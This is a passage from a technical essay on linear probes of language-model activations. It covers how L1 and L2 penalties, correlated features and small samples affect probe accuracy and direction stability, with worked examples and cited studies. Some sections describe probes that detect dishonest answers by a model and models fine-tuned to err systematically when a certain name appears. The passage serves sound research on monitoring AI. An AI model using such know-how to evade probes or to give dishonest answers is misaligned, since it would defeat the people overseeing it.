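The L1 penalty is the same however identical copies of a feature divide a given total weight, provided all the weights have the same sign. For example, ten weights of 0.05 have the same sum of absolute values as one weight of 0.5. Duplicating a feature therefore doesn't increase its total weight under L1. In the squared-error example, a single feature gets a weight of $c - \lambda/(2n)$ under L1, which is 0.50 when $c$ and $\lambda/n$ are both 1, and ten copies also get 0.50 in total. Under L2, a single feature gets 0.50 but ten copies get 0.91 in total.

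Hesterberg, Choi and colleagues (2008) explain in *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* that an L2 penalty pushes each weight towards zero in proportion to its size, so it pushes small weights only weakly. An L1 penalty pushes every non-zero weight equally hard. As the penalty decreases from a very high value, all the L2 weights become non-zero immediately, while the L1 weights become non-zero one at a time.

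Small differences between near-copies break the tie between divisions of weight with equal penalties, but chance can determine which division results. With the covariances of 0.50 and 0.51 above, an L1 penalty gives all the weight to the second feature unless the penalty is extremely weak ($\lambda/n$ below about 0.005). In a sample with the covariances reversed, the first feature would get the weight instead. Hussami and Tibshirani list, among the known limitations of the lasso, that it tends to keep only one of a group of highly correlated relevant features. They also note that when there are more features than examples, the lasso has a solution with no more non-zero weights than there are examples.

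Both penalties can make the weights a misleading guide to which features carry a signal. The L2 probe may spread a well-represented signal across so many features that each weight looks negligible. The L1 probe may give one feature a large weight and assign zero to others that are just as informative.

### The penalty along each principal component

Features in real activations overlap in more complicated ways than copies do, and principal components make this general case easier to analyse. They are perpendicular directions in feature space, chosen so that the scores along them are uncorrelated in the training data. The first component is the direction with the largest variance, and each later component has the largest variance among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

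Rotating the axes to line up with the components does not change the sum of the squared weights. The L2 penalty is therefore the same in the new coordinates, and because the scores are uncorrelated, the probe fits each one separately. The single-feature formula then applies to every component $k$:

$$w_k = \frac{c_k}{\sigma_k^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $c_k$ is the covariance of the component's score with the label and $\sigma_k^2$ is its variance. Compared with the unpenalised weight $c_k/\sigma_k^2$, the penalty multiplies the weight by $\sigma_k^2/(\sigma_k^2+\lambda/n)$. With $\lambda/n = 1$, a component with variance 10 keeps 91% of its weight, and one with variance 0.1 keeps 9%.

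Ten copies of a feature with variance 1 form a single component with variance 10, which is why the group kept 91% of its weight earlier. Standardising the features does not prevent this, because ten standardised copies still form a component with variance 10.

When $\lambda/n$ is much larger than every $\sigma_k^2$, the denominators are nearly equal, so the weights are nearly proportional to the covariances $c_k$. For a label of 0 or 1, a score's covariance with the label is the gap between its class means multiplied by $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the fraction of positive examples. That factor is the same for every component, so as $\lambda$ grows, the probe's weights shrink and its direction approaches the mean difference. AUROC doesn't depend on the overall size of the weights, so a heavily penalised probe can still rank prompts well if the mean-difference direction does. If the features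 were standardised first, the limit is the mean difference in standardised units. In raw units, this makes each feature's weight proportional to its gap divided by its variance, which still does not account for correlations between features.

The correlations that a strong penalty ignores include the ones that make suppressors useful. Hussami and Tibshirani observe that the elastic net adds a constant to the diagonal of the features' covariance matrix, which reduces the effective size of the correlations. A pure L2 penalty does the same. For a two-class probe fitted by squared error, the weights are proportional to

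$$\left(\Sigma + \tfrac{\lambda}{n} I\right)^{-1}\mathbf{d},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within a class, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{d}$ is the list of gaps between the class means. (The between-class part of the covariance changes the length of the weight vector but not its direction.) These would be the ideal weights if every feature had extra independent noise with variance $\lambda/n$. The actual features do not have that noise, so the probe is too cautious about subtracting one feature from another.

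In the earlier suppressor example, the ideal score $x_1 - 0.9x_2$ has a separation of 4.59, compared with 2 for feature 1 alone. With $\lambda/n = 1$, the probe uses $x_1 - 0.45x_2$, which has a separation of 3.19. With $\lambda/n = 10$, the separation drops to 2.16, barely above that of feature 1 alone. A researcher seeing this result might conclude that feature 2 was redundant, when the penalty had prevented the probe from using it.

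### Fitting without a penalty

A probe can spread weight across correlated features even when $\lambda$ is zero. Many probes are trained by gradient descent, which starts from initial weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error. If two identical features both start with a weight of zero, their weights receive the same adjustment at every step and stay equal throughout training.

Each step of gradient descent adds a weighted sum of the training activations to the weight vector. If the vector starts at zero, it always remains a weighted sum of those activations. When many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly, gradient descent on squared error therefore converges to the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. An L2 penalty selects the same vector as its strength shrinks to zero.

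Stopping training early has much the same effect as a stronger penalty. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the first step from zero weights points along the mean-difference direction. Later steps adjust the weights on high-variance components quickly and those on low-variance components slowly, so a probe stopped early makes little use of the low-variance components.

Logistic regression may have no finite solution. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAPTOR* that if some weights separate the training classes perfectly, doubling all of them reduces the loss every time. To test how common this is, they fitted linear classifiers to six datasets at each of 28 layers of a language model. The classifiers reached zero training error in 152 of the 168 cases, though this count is approximate because some fits gave convergence warnings. As training continues on separable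 data, the direction of the weights approaches the one with the widest margin. Identical features share their weight equally in that solution too, because it achieves a fixed margin with the smallest sum of squared weights.

### When the full classifier does worse than its best feature

Even one redundant feature can reduce a regularised probe's separation. Suppose feature A has a separation of 2, and feature B is a copy of A with independent noise of the same variance added, which gives it a separation of 1.41. Once A is known, B adds no information about the class, so its ideal weight is zero. With $\lambda/n = 1$, the formula above gives B half as much weight as A, and the probe's separation is 1.90, compared with 2 for A alone. As the penalty grows, the two weights approach equality and the separation falls towards 1.79.

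The loss is much larger when a weak signal has many copies. Suppose one strong feature has a separation of 2 and fifty identical features each have a separation of 1, with noise independent of the strong feature's. The fifty copies contain no more information than one, so the best weighted sum has a separation of $\sqrt{2^2+1^2} = 2.24$. In that sum, the fifty copies together have half the weight of the strong feature.

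A very strong penalty weights each feature by its own mean difference, which is 2 for the strong feature and 1 for each copy. The copies then have a total weight of 50. The gap between the class means of the score is $2\times2 + 50\times1 = 54$. The strong feature adds $2^2 = 4$ to the variance, and the copies, whose noise is identical, add $50^2 = 2{,}500$. The separation is therefore

$$\frac{54}{\sqrt{2504}} = 1.08.$$

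Under the normal model, this probe has an AUROC of 0.78, while the strong feature alone has 0.92. The calculation uses the true means and variances, so the loss doesn't come from small samples. More data would help only if the penalty stayed fixed as $n$ grew, so that $\lambda/n$ shrank.

This happens only when the penalty is strong and the weak signal is the duplicated one. The table shows the separation at several penalty strengths, with every feature scaled to a standard deviation of 1 within a class. The middle column shows the reverse case, with fifty copies of the strong feature and one weak feature. The last column is the suppressor example.

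| $\lambda/n$ | Weak feature copied 50 times | Strong feature copied 50 times | Suppressor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.59 |
| 0.1 | 2.23 | 2.23 | 4.51 |
| 1 | 2.13 | 2.19 | 3.19 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.05 | 2.16 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 2.01 | 2.02 |
| No limit | 1.08 | 2.01 | 2.00 |

When the weak feature is duplicated, the full classifier performs worse than its best single feature once $\lambda/n$ exceeds about 1.8. A researcher who tuned the penalty on separate validation data would choose a smaller value and avoid most of the loss. At $\lambda/n = 0.1$, the loss is negligible.

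When the strong feature is the duplicated one, the full classifier never does worse than its best feature, however strong the penalty. As the penalty grows, the classifier ends up matching that feature, at 2.01, because the duplicated signal overwhelms the weak one. The weak feature is complementary, even though the match makes it look redundant, and a smaller penalty would let the probe use it.

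An L1 penalty avoids the problem in both versions. Since copies get no extra weight, the strong signal enters the probe first and the weak one joins it as the penalty weakens. The separation rises from 2.00 to 2.24 and never falls below that of the best feature.

In scikit-learn's logistic regression, the quantity that corresponds to $\lambda/n$ is roughly $4/(Cn)$, as long as the predicted probabilities are not far from one half. Tsatsos's probes on XSTest use $C = 1$ and at most 450 prompts, which gives about 0.01 if all the prompts are used for training. With that many prompts, $C$ would have to be about 0.005 to make the fifty-copies probe worse than its best feature, so the default penalty of $C = 1$ is mild by this measure. However, the approximation understates the penalty's effect on a probe that separates its training data confidently, because the logistic loss flattens as the probabilities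 approach 0 and 1.

### Weights that change while accuracy does not

Hesterberg and colleagues illustrate unstable weights with a study that predicted disease progression in 442 diabetes patients from ten measurements. Two blood measurements, S1 and S2, had a correlation of 0.90. When the L1 penalty became weak enough for both to enter the model, their weights grew rapidly in opposite directions and largely cancelled out, so the predictions for those patients changed little. Small changes in the data could have changed the weights a great deal. The predictions might also fail on new patients if S1 and S2 were related differently, just as a suppressor stops helping when its correlation changes.

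*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) shows how much the penalty alone can change which features appear important. Bensmail used L2-penalised logistic regression to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. Bensmail split the patients into training and test sets in 100 different ways and fitted a model to each training set at each of 100 penalty strengths, producing 10,000 models. This kind of regression has a single best solution for a given training set and penalty, so models trained on the same patients differed only because their penalties did.

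Both the weakly and the strongly penalised models were about 98% accurate, with the strongly penalised ones better by 0.21 percentage points on average. But different genes ranked highest in the two groups. HMGCS2 was in the top 50 of the strongly penalised group in 73 of the 100 divisions and never in the top 50 of the weakly penalised group. CCK was in the top 50 of the strongly penalised group in 2 divisions and of the weakly penalised group in 87. These rankings come from standard methods for attributing a model's predictions to its inputs, averaged over borderline patients, so they reflect the genes' values as well as their weights.

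Biologists often fit models at several penalty strengths, average the explanations and report the top genes. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who did this twice with the same data, once with penalties centred on a strong one ($C = 0.01$) and once with penalties centred on a weak one ($C = 10$). Average accuracy differed by 0.06 points between the two ranges. Twelve genes characteristic of weak penalties appeared in none of the 50 reports from the strong range, and HMGCS2 and six other genes characteristic of strong penalties appeared in none from the weak range. If each researcher set aside the 25 genes common to both groups and chose ten others for follow-up, the two lists shared 2.4 genes on average.

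Correlated genes are a plausible cause of the differing explanations. In a synthetic test, Bensmail duplicated one informative signal and found that redundancy alone could produce several different explanations. When the real data were reduced to principal components, which are uncorrelated, the explanations merged into a single group. Bensmail says this result is consistent with correlation being the cause but does not prove it, because the reduction also discarded most directions in the data. Rotating to the full set of components would discard none. Without rescaling, this rotation would leave an L2 probe's predictions unchanged and alter only the coordinates of its weights.

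The genes themselves also fit the theory, under which a strong penalty should favour genes whose own means differ greatly between tumour and normal tissue. Bensmail checked each gene separately at 30 sites that had supplied tissue. Of the twelve genes most characteristic of strong penalties, ten differed between tumour and normal tissue in the same direction at most sites, compared with five of the twelve most characteristic of weak penalties. Several of the weak-penalty genes differed in opposite directions at different sites, as expected of genes that identify the type of tissue. A weakly penalised model could use such genes to correct for differences between tissues, much as the suppressor corrects for alarming words, but Bensmail did not test this explanation.

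A list of the largest weights in a language-model probe describes one probe fitted at one penalty. A feature missing from the list may be just as informative as those on it, and another probe with almost the same accuracy could produce a different list.

### Choosing the penalty in language-model probes

Gao and colleagues studied how the penalty affects a probe's accuracy and the stability of its direction. They care about stability because they use the direction for steering, adding it to a model's activations to change the model's behaviour. Their method, RAPTOR, is an L2-penalised logistic regression on standardised activations. For each layer, they try 100 penalty strengths and keep the one with the highest validation accuracy.

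The RAPTOR paper compares its tuned regression with the same regression at a fixed penalty, using six language models and six datasets on subjects such as sarcasm, hate speech and factual claims. The fixed penalty is equivalent to scikit-learn's default of $C = 1$, and RAPTOR tried penalties from 10,000 times stronger than this to 100 times weaker. At the best layer, tuning raised average accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, but the gain varied widely between datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B, tuning raised accuracy from 69.8% to 77.0% on hate speech but lowered it from 99.8% to 99.5% on statements about cities.

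Comparing one feature with a full classifier at the default penalty setting can therefore be unfair to the full classifier. A single feature needs no penalty, so a poorly chosen penalty lowers only the full classifier's accuracy. A loss of seven points would be enough to make a clear win for the full classifier look like a tie.

To measure stability, Gao and colleagues randomly removed 20% of the training and validation examples, fitted the probe again, and repeated this 20 times. They calculated the average cosine similarity between the resulting directions, ignoring sign. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, the median score was 0.90 for the tuned probes and 0.81 for the fixed-penalty ones. The tuned probes were more stable in 15 of the 18. Any two runs shared about 80% of their examples, so directions fitted to entirely separate samples would probably agree less.

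The mean-difference direction was even more stable, with a median of 0.99. But a stable direction can still separate the classes poorly. In the fifty-copies example, the strong-penalty limit is the mean-difference direction. It would hardly vary between large samples, yet it achieves less than half the separation of the best direction.

Gao and colleagues also give a mathematical account of why the penalty affects stability. They split the fitted weight vector into a part along the true direction, of length $\alpha$, and a part perpendicular to it, of length $\sigma$. If two probes trained on separate samples have unrelated perpendicular parts, the cosine similarity between them is about

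$$\frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2+\sigma^2}.$$

For example, the similarity is only 0.5 when the two parts are equally long. Changing $\lambda$ changes the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\sigma$, which affects both the accuracy and the stability of the probe. The theory predicts that this dependence need not be monotonic, so an intermediate penalty can work best.

The model assumes that the features are independent and have equal variances, which makes the mean-difference direction the true direction. A strong penalty therefore never pulls the probe towards a worse one. The theory covers how a penalty can reduce the effect of random errors in the weights, but not the harm from spreading weight among correlated features. With real activations, a single $\lambda$ has to balance that benefit against that harm.

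The experiments suggest that random errors are often the bigger problem at default settings. Bensmail's strongly penalised models were slightly more accurate than the weakly penalised ones, and the default $C = 1$ was on the weak side in all 100 data splits. Gao and colleagues' tuned probes were more accurate and more stable than the default ones, as we would expect if validation usually selected a stronger penalty. If so, a full classifier that performs worse than a single feature at $C = 1$ is more likely to have too little regularisation than too much.

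## How small training samples favour simpler directions

The training sample introduces random errors into a probe's weights. A different set of labelled prompts would give slightly different class means and correlations, and therefore a different direction. The more quantities a probe estimates from the same prompts, the more these errors reduce its accuracy, so a single feature can outperform a full classifier simply because it requires fewer estimates.

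### The error in an estimated direction

The effect of a small training sample is easiest to calculate for the mean-difference direction. Suppose a probe has $p$ features that are uncorrelated within each class and have a standard deviation of 1. If the true gaps between the class means are $d_1, \dots, d_p$, the best possible separation is $\Delta = \sqrt{\sum_j d_j^2}$. A researcher estimates each gap from $n$ harmful and $n$ harmless prompts. Each class mean has a variance of $1/n$, so the estimated gap is $w_j = d_j + e_j$, where the error $e_j$ has a variance of $2/n$.

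The researcher then uses the estimated gaps as weights and scores new prompts. The gap between the mean scores is $\sum_j w_j d_j$. Positive and negative errors largely cancel in this sum, which leaves about $\Delta^2$. The variance of the score within a class is $\sum_j w_j^2$, and here the errors can't cancel because they are squared. They add about $2/n$ for each feature, or $2p/n$ in total. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives

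$$d' \approx \frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{\Delta^2 + 2p/n}}.$$

Suppose one feature has a separation of 2 and the other 3,999 are irrelevant. With 50 prompts per class, $2p/n$ is 160 and the full direction has a separation of 0.31, or an AUROC of 0.59. With 5,000 prompts per class, its separation rises to 1.69, or an AUROC of 0.88. The informative feature alone has a separation of 2 in both cases, because only the sign of a lone weight affects the ranking. Even with 50 prompts per class, the estimated gap would have to be off by ten standard errors for the sign to be wrong.

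| Number of features | 50 per class | 500 per class | 5,000 per class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.91 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 1.41 | 1.91 | 1.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 1.41 | 1.91 |
| 4,000 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 1.69 |

The probe needs about 2.1 prompts per class for every feature to reach 90% of the best separation at $\Delta = 2$. With 4,000 features, that is about 8,500 prompts per class, but XSTest has only 450 prompts in total.

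How the features share the signal strongly affects a single feature's result, but not the formula for the full direction, which depends on the total signal. If 4,000 features divided a separation of 2 equally, each would have a separation of 0.03, and the full direction would be far better than any one of them even with 50 prompts per class.

Whether the best single feature or a direction fitted to all the features separates the classes better can depend on the sample size. Suppose the best feature has a separation of 1.5 and all 4,000 together could reach 3. The fitted direction achieves 0.69 with 50 training prompts per class, matches the single feature at about 300, and reaches 1.80 with 500. A researcher with 300 prompts per class might conclude that the other features were redundant, even though they contain three quarters of the squared separation.

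Choosing the single feature also requires data. Among 4,000 irrelevant features, the largest chance gap is typically about 0.75 with 50 prompts per class, so a feature with a true gap of 2 stands out. With five prompts per class, the largest chance gap is about 2.4, and an irrelevant feature would often look best. *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* (Fan and Fan, 2008) gives conditions under which ranking features by a two-sample t-statistic (the estimated gap divided by its standard error) separates the informative features from the irrelevant ones with probability approaching 1 as the sample grows.

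### Which extra features add error

Exact copies of a feature add no estimation error. If chance makes the estimated gap too large for one copy, it makes the gap too large by the same amount for the others, so the copies always get equal weights and the direction stays the same. Irrelevant features with independent noise each shift the direction in a different way.

A more general version of the formula covers the cases in between. If the features have covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and gaps $\mathbf{d}$, the mean-difference direction achieves about

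$$d' \approx \frac{\mathbf{d}^\top\mathbf{d}}{\sqrt{\mathbf{d}^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf{d} + \frac{2}{n}\sum_{j,k}\Sigma_{jk}^2}}.$$

For uncorrelated features with unit variance, the sum of squared entries is $p$, which gives the earlier formula. For 4,000 features that each have a separation of 2 and a within-class correlation of 0.9, the best separation is 2.11, and 50 prompts per class are enough to reach 2.10. Redundant features therefore lead to ties between the single direction and the classifier. They can cause a loss through weight spreading, as in the fifty-copies example, but they barely increase the estimation error.

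Irrelevant features with a large variance add much more error, because the general formula squares each feature's variance. An irrelevant feature with a standard deviation of 10 adds as much error as 10,000 irrelevant features with a standard deviation of 1. If a researcher combines one such feature with the informative one and uses 50 prompts per class, the separation drops from 2 to about 0.3 in a typical sample. Standardising the features solves this problem, but a group of correlated irrelevant features still forms a high-variance component afterwards. So although the mean-difference direction is simple to compute, it doesn't always have the least estimation error.

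Even informative features can make a classifier worse when the training sample is small. If one feature has a gap of 2, adding 1,000 features with a gap of 0.1 each would raise the separation from 2 to 3.74 with unlimited data. With 50 prompts per class, adding them lowers the separation to 1.90, and with 500 it raises the separation to 3.30. As long as the accumulated error is small compared with the signal, adding a feature helps only if its gap is larger than the standard error of the estimated gap, which is about $\sqrt{2/n}$.

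Fan and Fan call this problem noise accumulation. They analyse the independence rule, which weights each feature by its estimated gap divided by its variance and ignores all correlations. For standardised features, these weights give essentially the mean-difference direction. With equal class sizes and independent features, their bound on the error rate reduces to $1 - \Phi(d'/2)$, with $d'$ given by the first formula above. The probe with 4,000 features and 50 prompts per class would misclassify 44% of new prompts, compared with 16% for the informative feature alone.

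Their theorem also shows that when $p$ grows much faster than $n$, the worst-case error rate approaches 50% if $\Delta^2$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{p/n}$. This can happen even when $\Delta$ grows without limit, in which case a classifier with the true weights would make almost no mistakes. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) credits Fan and Fan with the first quantitative account of noise accumulation in classification. It also cites a result that the error rate of a distance-based classifier tends to zero if $\Delta^4$ grows faster than $p$.

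A second theorem by Fan and Fan explains why the limit is 50%. When a classifier projects the data onto a random direction, its error rate tends to 50% under mild conditions, because almost every direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the signal. An estimated direction made up mostly of error is close to random. In the example with 50 prompts per class, the estimated direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.16 to the true direction.

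As a remedy, Fan and Fan rank features by the t-statistic, keep the top $m$ and apply the independence rule to those. They choose $m$ from a bound on the classification error, and the chosen $m$ can be smaller than the number of informative features.

### What a fitted probe gains by using correlations

When features correlate, the best weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{d}$, which generally point in a different direction from the mean difference $\mathbf{d}$. The two directions coincide only if $\mathbf{d}$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, meaning that multiplying it by $\Sigma$ changes its length but not its direction. This is true of uncorrelated features with equal variances, and also of equally correlated features with equal gaps. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) states the same condition for standardised features and gives an example where it fails, in which the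 independence rule has an error rate of 30.9% and the fitted rule 6.7%. These rates correspond to separations of 1 and 3, and assume that the means and covariances are known exactly.

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark illustrate the difference with true and false statements. The activations for each class form a cloud, and the two clouds are offset along a truth direction. Both clouds are also stretched along a second direction, which is unrelated to truth but not perpendicular to the truth direction.

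In a made-up example, the centres of the two clouds are 2 apart along a horizontal axis. The unrelated variation lies along a line at 45° with a variance of 2, and noise adds a variance of 0.25 in every direction. The mean-difference direction is horizontal and picks up half the variance of the unrelated variation, which gives a separation of 1.79. The fitted direction tilts 39° away from horizontal, so it is almost perpendicular to the 45° line. It captures less of the gap between the clouds but avoids nearly all the unrelated variation, which raises the separation to 2.98 and the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.98. This is the suppressor effect again, and the improvement again depends on the unrelated variation keeping its pattern in new data.

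### What the correlations cost to estimate

A mean-difference direction on $p$ features requires $p$ estimated gaps. A fitted direction also depends on the covariance matrix, which has $p(p+1)/2$ distinct entries, or about eight million when $p = 4{,}000$. For Fisher's linear discriminant, which plugs the estimated means and covariances into $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{d}$, a standard approximation for normal features is

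$$d' \approx \frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{\Delta^2+2p/n}}\,\sqrt{1-\frac{p}{2n}}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the best separation that the true covariances allow, and $p$ must be smaller than $2n$. The second factor reduces this separation because the covariances have to be estimated. It approaches zero as $p$ approaches $2n$, where the estimated covariance matrix stops being invertible.

The table compares the two directions for 100 features, one of which has a gap of 2. In the middle column, all the features are uncorrelated. In the last column, one of the other features is a suppressor that correlates with the informative feature at 0.9, so the best separation is 4.59. The suppressor changes the mean-difference values by less than 0.01.

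| Prompts per class | Mean difference | Fitted, no correlations | Fitted, with a suppressor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55 | 1.44 | 0.44 | 1.28 |
| 100 | 1.63 | 1.15 | 3.10 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.55 | 3.88 |
| 1,000 | 1.95 | 1.90 | 4.45 |

When there is no interference to cancel, the fitted direction is always worse than the simpler one, although the gap is small by 1,000 prompts per class. With a strong suppressor, the fitted direction is slightly worse with 55 prompts per class but clearly better with 100 or more.

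Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, proved a general version of this trade-off. They wanted to explain why classifiers that wrongly assume independent features often do better in practice, such as in classifying image textures. If $p$ grows faster than $n$, the worst-case error rate of Fisher's discriminant approaches 50%, even when a pseudo-inverse replaces the inverse of the covariance matrix, which no longer exists. A classifier that assumes independence can still work if the correlations are not too extreme.

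Bickel and Levina measure how extreme the correlations are by $K$, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. In large samples, the independence rule keeps at least a fraction $2\sqrt{K}/(1+K)$ of the best separation. This minimum is 100% when $K=1$, 75% when $K=5$ and 35% when $K=30$. On leukaemia gene data, where they estimated $K$ to be roughly 30, the independence rule did much better than Fisher's discriminant.

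With equally correlated features, $K$ grows in proportion to the number of features and the guarantee disappears. The independence rule can then do much worse than the best weighted sum. In the earlier example of a hundred features with separations of 2.2 and 1.8, the best weighted sum reaches 6.67, while the mean-difference direction reaches only 2.13.

Bickel and Levina find that the independence rule still works when $p$ is much larger than $n$, while Fan and Fan find that it can be no better than guessing. The results differ because Bickel and Levina assume that the class means become small in later coordinates at a known rate. They shrink their estimates of those means towards zero, so irrelevant features add little error. Fan and Fan don't assume that anyone knows where the signal is.

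A probe with an L2 penalty lies between Fisher's discriminant and the mean-difference direction. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, found that even linear probes can be too complex for some tasks and overfit. They choose the penalty by maximising the Bayesian model evidence, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior distribution of weights that the penalty implies. This doesn't require a validation set, which is useful when labels are scarce. Earlier studies had found that probes sometimes work as well on random representations as on trained ones, which Immer and colleagues attribute to overfitting. With their method, random representations outperformed trained ones on none of 28 tasks.

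### Reducing the number of features without labels

Unlabelled text is plentiful, and using it to choose a few directions before looking at any labels can reduce estimation error. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026) analysed this strategy mathematically in *Optimal Representation Size*. In their model, a learner finds the top $m$ principal components of an unlabelled data set, discards the rest, and fits a linear regression to a separate labelled set. The learner predicts a number rather than a class, but the trade-off is similar to the one in classification.

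Their formula for the error in the weights has three parts. Some of the signal is missing, because it lies in the discarded directions or because there are too few labels to recover it. Some of it leaks, because discarded directions that correlate with retained ones distort the retained weights. The last part is variance from noise in the labels and from the signal the learner cannot see. When $m$ is smaller than the number of labelled examples $n_l$, this noise is multiplied by

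$$\frac{m}{n_l-m}.$$

With 100 labelled examples, the factor is 0.11 for 10 components, 1 for 50 and 9 for 90. It becomes infinite when the number of components equals the number of labels, then falls again. At 200 components it is 1 again, but 100 labels can't determine 200 weights, so the fit misses more of the signal.

Njaradi and colleagues find that compressing as much as possible works best when unlabelled data is abundant and labels are few. When unlabelled data is scarce, the estimated components are unreliable, and keeping more of them works better. The researchers report a similar pattern in linear probes fitted to pretrained language models.

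This supports the idea that a low-dimensional probe can be the better choice when there are few labels, but the single strongest component won't necessarily detect a particular concept. The mathematical model has one dominant direction in the unlabelled data, and how much compression helps depends on how closely the labels follow that direction. Harmfulness, for example, might vary mainly along a low-variance component, which this compression would discard.

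### A handful of positive examples

Safety researchers may have thousands of examples of normal behaviour and only a few of the behaviour they want to detect. If there are $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative examples, the error in each estimated gap has a variance of $1/n_+ + 1/n_-$, so the term $2p/n$ becomes $p(1/n_+ + 1/n_-)$. Adding negative examples to a balanced set can at most halve this term, which is the same reduction as doubling the number of examples in both classes.

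Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether extra negative examples improve probes. They trained probes to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9b and to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For each task, they compared training on equal numbers of positives and negatives with training on the same positives and a larger set of negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds and used balanced test sets.

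With one to ten positive examples, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the average gains were 0.000 and 0.007. The formula gives a similar pattern. With $\Delta = 2$, 20 independent features and five positives, going from five negatives to 1,750 raises the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84. With 100 positives, the same change raises it by about 0.005. The number of features was chosen arbitrarily, not estimated from the experiment.

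The number of coordinates in a model's activations is a poor guide to how much data a probe needs. Activations in Gemma-2-9b have thousands of coordinates, and if these behaved as independent, equally noisy features, five positive examples would be nearly useless. Larger models generally have longer activations, yet Tyagi and Heimersheim found that larger Qwen3 models tended to need fewer positive examples, with some exceptions. A stronger signal, or noise confined to fewer directions, can more than make up for the extra coordinates.

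They also asked another language model to write synthetic spam based on the few real examples. Using this spam to double the number of positive examples raised the AUROC by 0.026, roughly as much as doubling the number of real examples. Multiplying the positives by ten or twenty made the probes worse, probably because the probes began to fit the generator's style. Some of the generated emails were also very similar to each other. Near-copies of an example do little to reduce estimation error, just as copies of a feature do little to increase it.

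The experiment supports training probes with few positive examples, but it doesn't show whether mean-difference or fitted probes work better with so few. Its simplest probe measures an activation's cosine similarity to the average activation of each class, which is similar but not identical to the mean-difference method. Tyagi and Heimersheim leave a direct test of mean-difference probes to future work.

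### Whether another sample gives the same direction

Estimation error also makes directions vary from one sample to another. In the simple model of uncorrelated features, the expected cosine similarity between mean-difference directions from two separate samples is about

$$r = \frac{\Delta^2}{\Delta^2+2p/n}.$$

This is Gao and colleagues' stability formula, with $\alpha^2=\Delta^2$ and $\sigma^2 = 2p/n$. Combining it with the formula for separation gives $d' = \Delta\sqrt{r}$. A direction with an agreement of $r = 0.10$ would still have 32% of the best separation, so a probe can classify above chance even when training on a new sample would give a nearly perpendicular direction.

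Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, measured this kind of agreement for sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They tested four language models on 100 pairs of messages per language. Each pair had a pleased and an annoyed message about the same topic. They used ten of the 25 topics to choose a layer, then repeatedly split the other fifteen into two groups, computed a direction from each group and took the cosine similarity between the two directions. No topic appeared in both groups, whereas the samples in Gao and colleagues' stability test overlapped.

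For the final token of English messages in Gemma 4 E2B, the agreement was 0.86 for mean-difference directions and 0.52 for the weights of an L2-penalised logistic probe. Even so, a logistic probe at the same layer classified 98% of test messages correctly. In Yoruba, the agreement for mean-difference directions was only about 0.10, and the probe's accuracy was 62.5%, still above chance.

Mean-difference directions agreed more than probe weights in all 23 combinations of model, language and type of activation that Said and colleagues could compare. In 17 of them, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The comparison somewhat favours the mean-difference method, because the researchers chose the layers to maximise its agreement and fitted every probe at $C=1$, without tuning the penalty. Gao and colleagues also found higher agreement for mean-difference directions when they tuned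 the probes, so the choice of layer and penalty probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

Agreement doesn't guarantee that a direction measures the intended concept. When Said and colleagues dropped their check for sentence length, one combination for Yoruba selected a layer with an agreement of 0.94. That layer's direction was almost identical to one that separated long messages from short ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.997.

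### Performance on different kinds of input

If the test data come from a different source than the training data, a fitted probe has another disadvantage, because it relies on correlations that may have changed. The mean-difference direction relies only on the class means, although those can change too.

The mean difference did best in an early comparison of this kind. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, fine-tuned 24 models to judge addition problems correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice, and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. They trained probes to detect correct sums on Alice's easy problems and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The mean-difference probe had an average AUROC of 0.81, against 0.74 for logistic regression and 0.73 for Fisher's discriminant. It beat both on each of the three sets of prompt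 templates.

Mallen and Belrose used 4,096 training examples, about as many as the numbers in one activation of the larger models. Estimation error could therefore have contributed to the gap, but so could the changes in difficulty and persona, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects from estimation error.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) is a medical study that compared probes on familiar and unfamiliar styles of writing. The researchers had a language model rewrite 500 exam questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer, as textbook prose, patient language, clinical notes and casual internet language. They trained logistic and mean-difference probes to tell correct answers from wrong ones on the textbook versions of 400 questions, using the activations of four language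 models with two to eight billion parameters. Both kinds of probe used the same layer, and the logistic probes had an L2 penalty at $C=1$.

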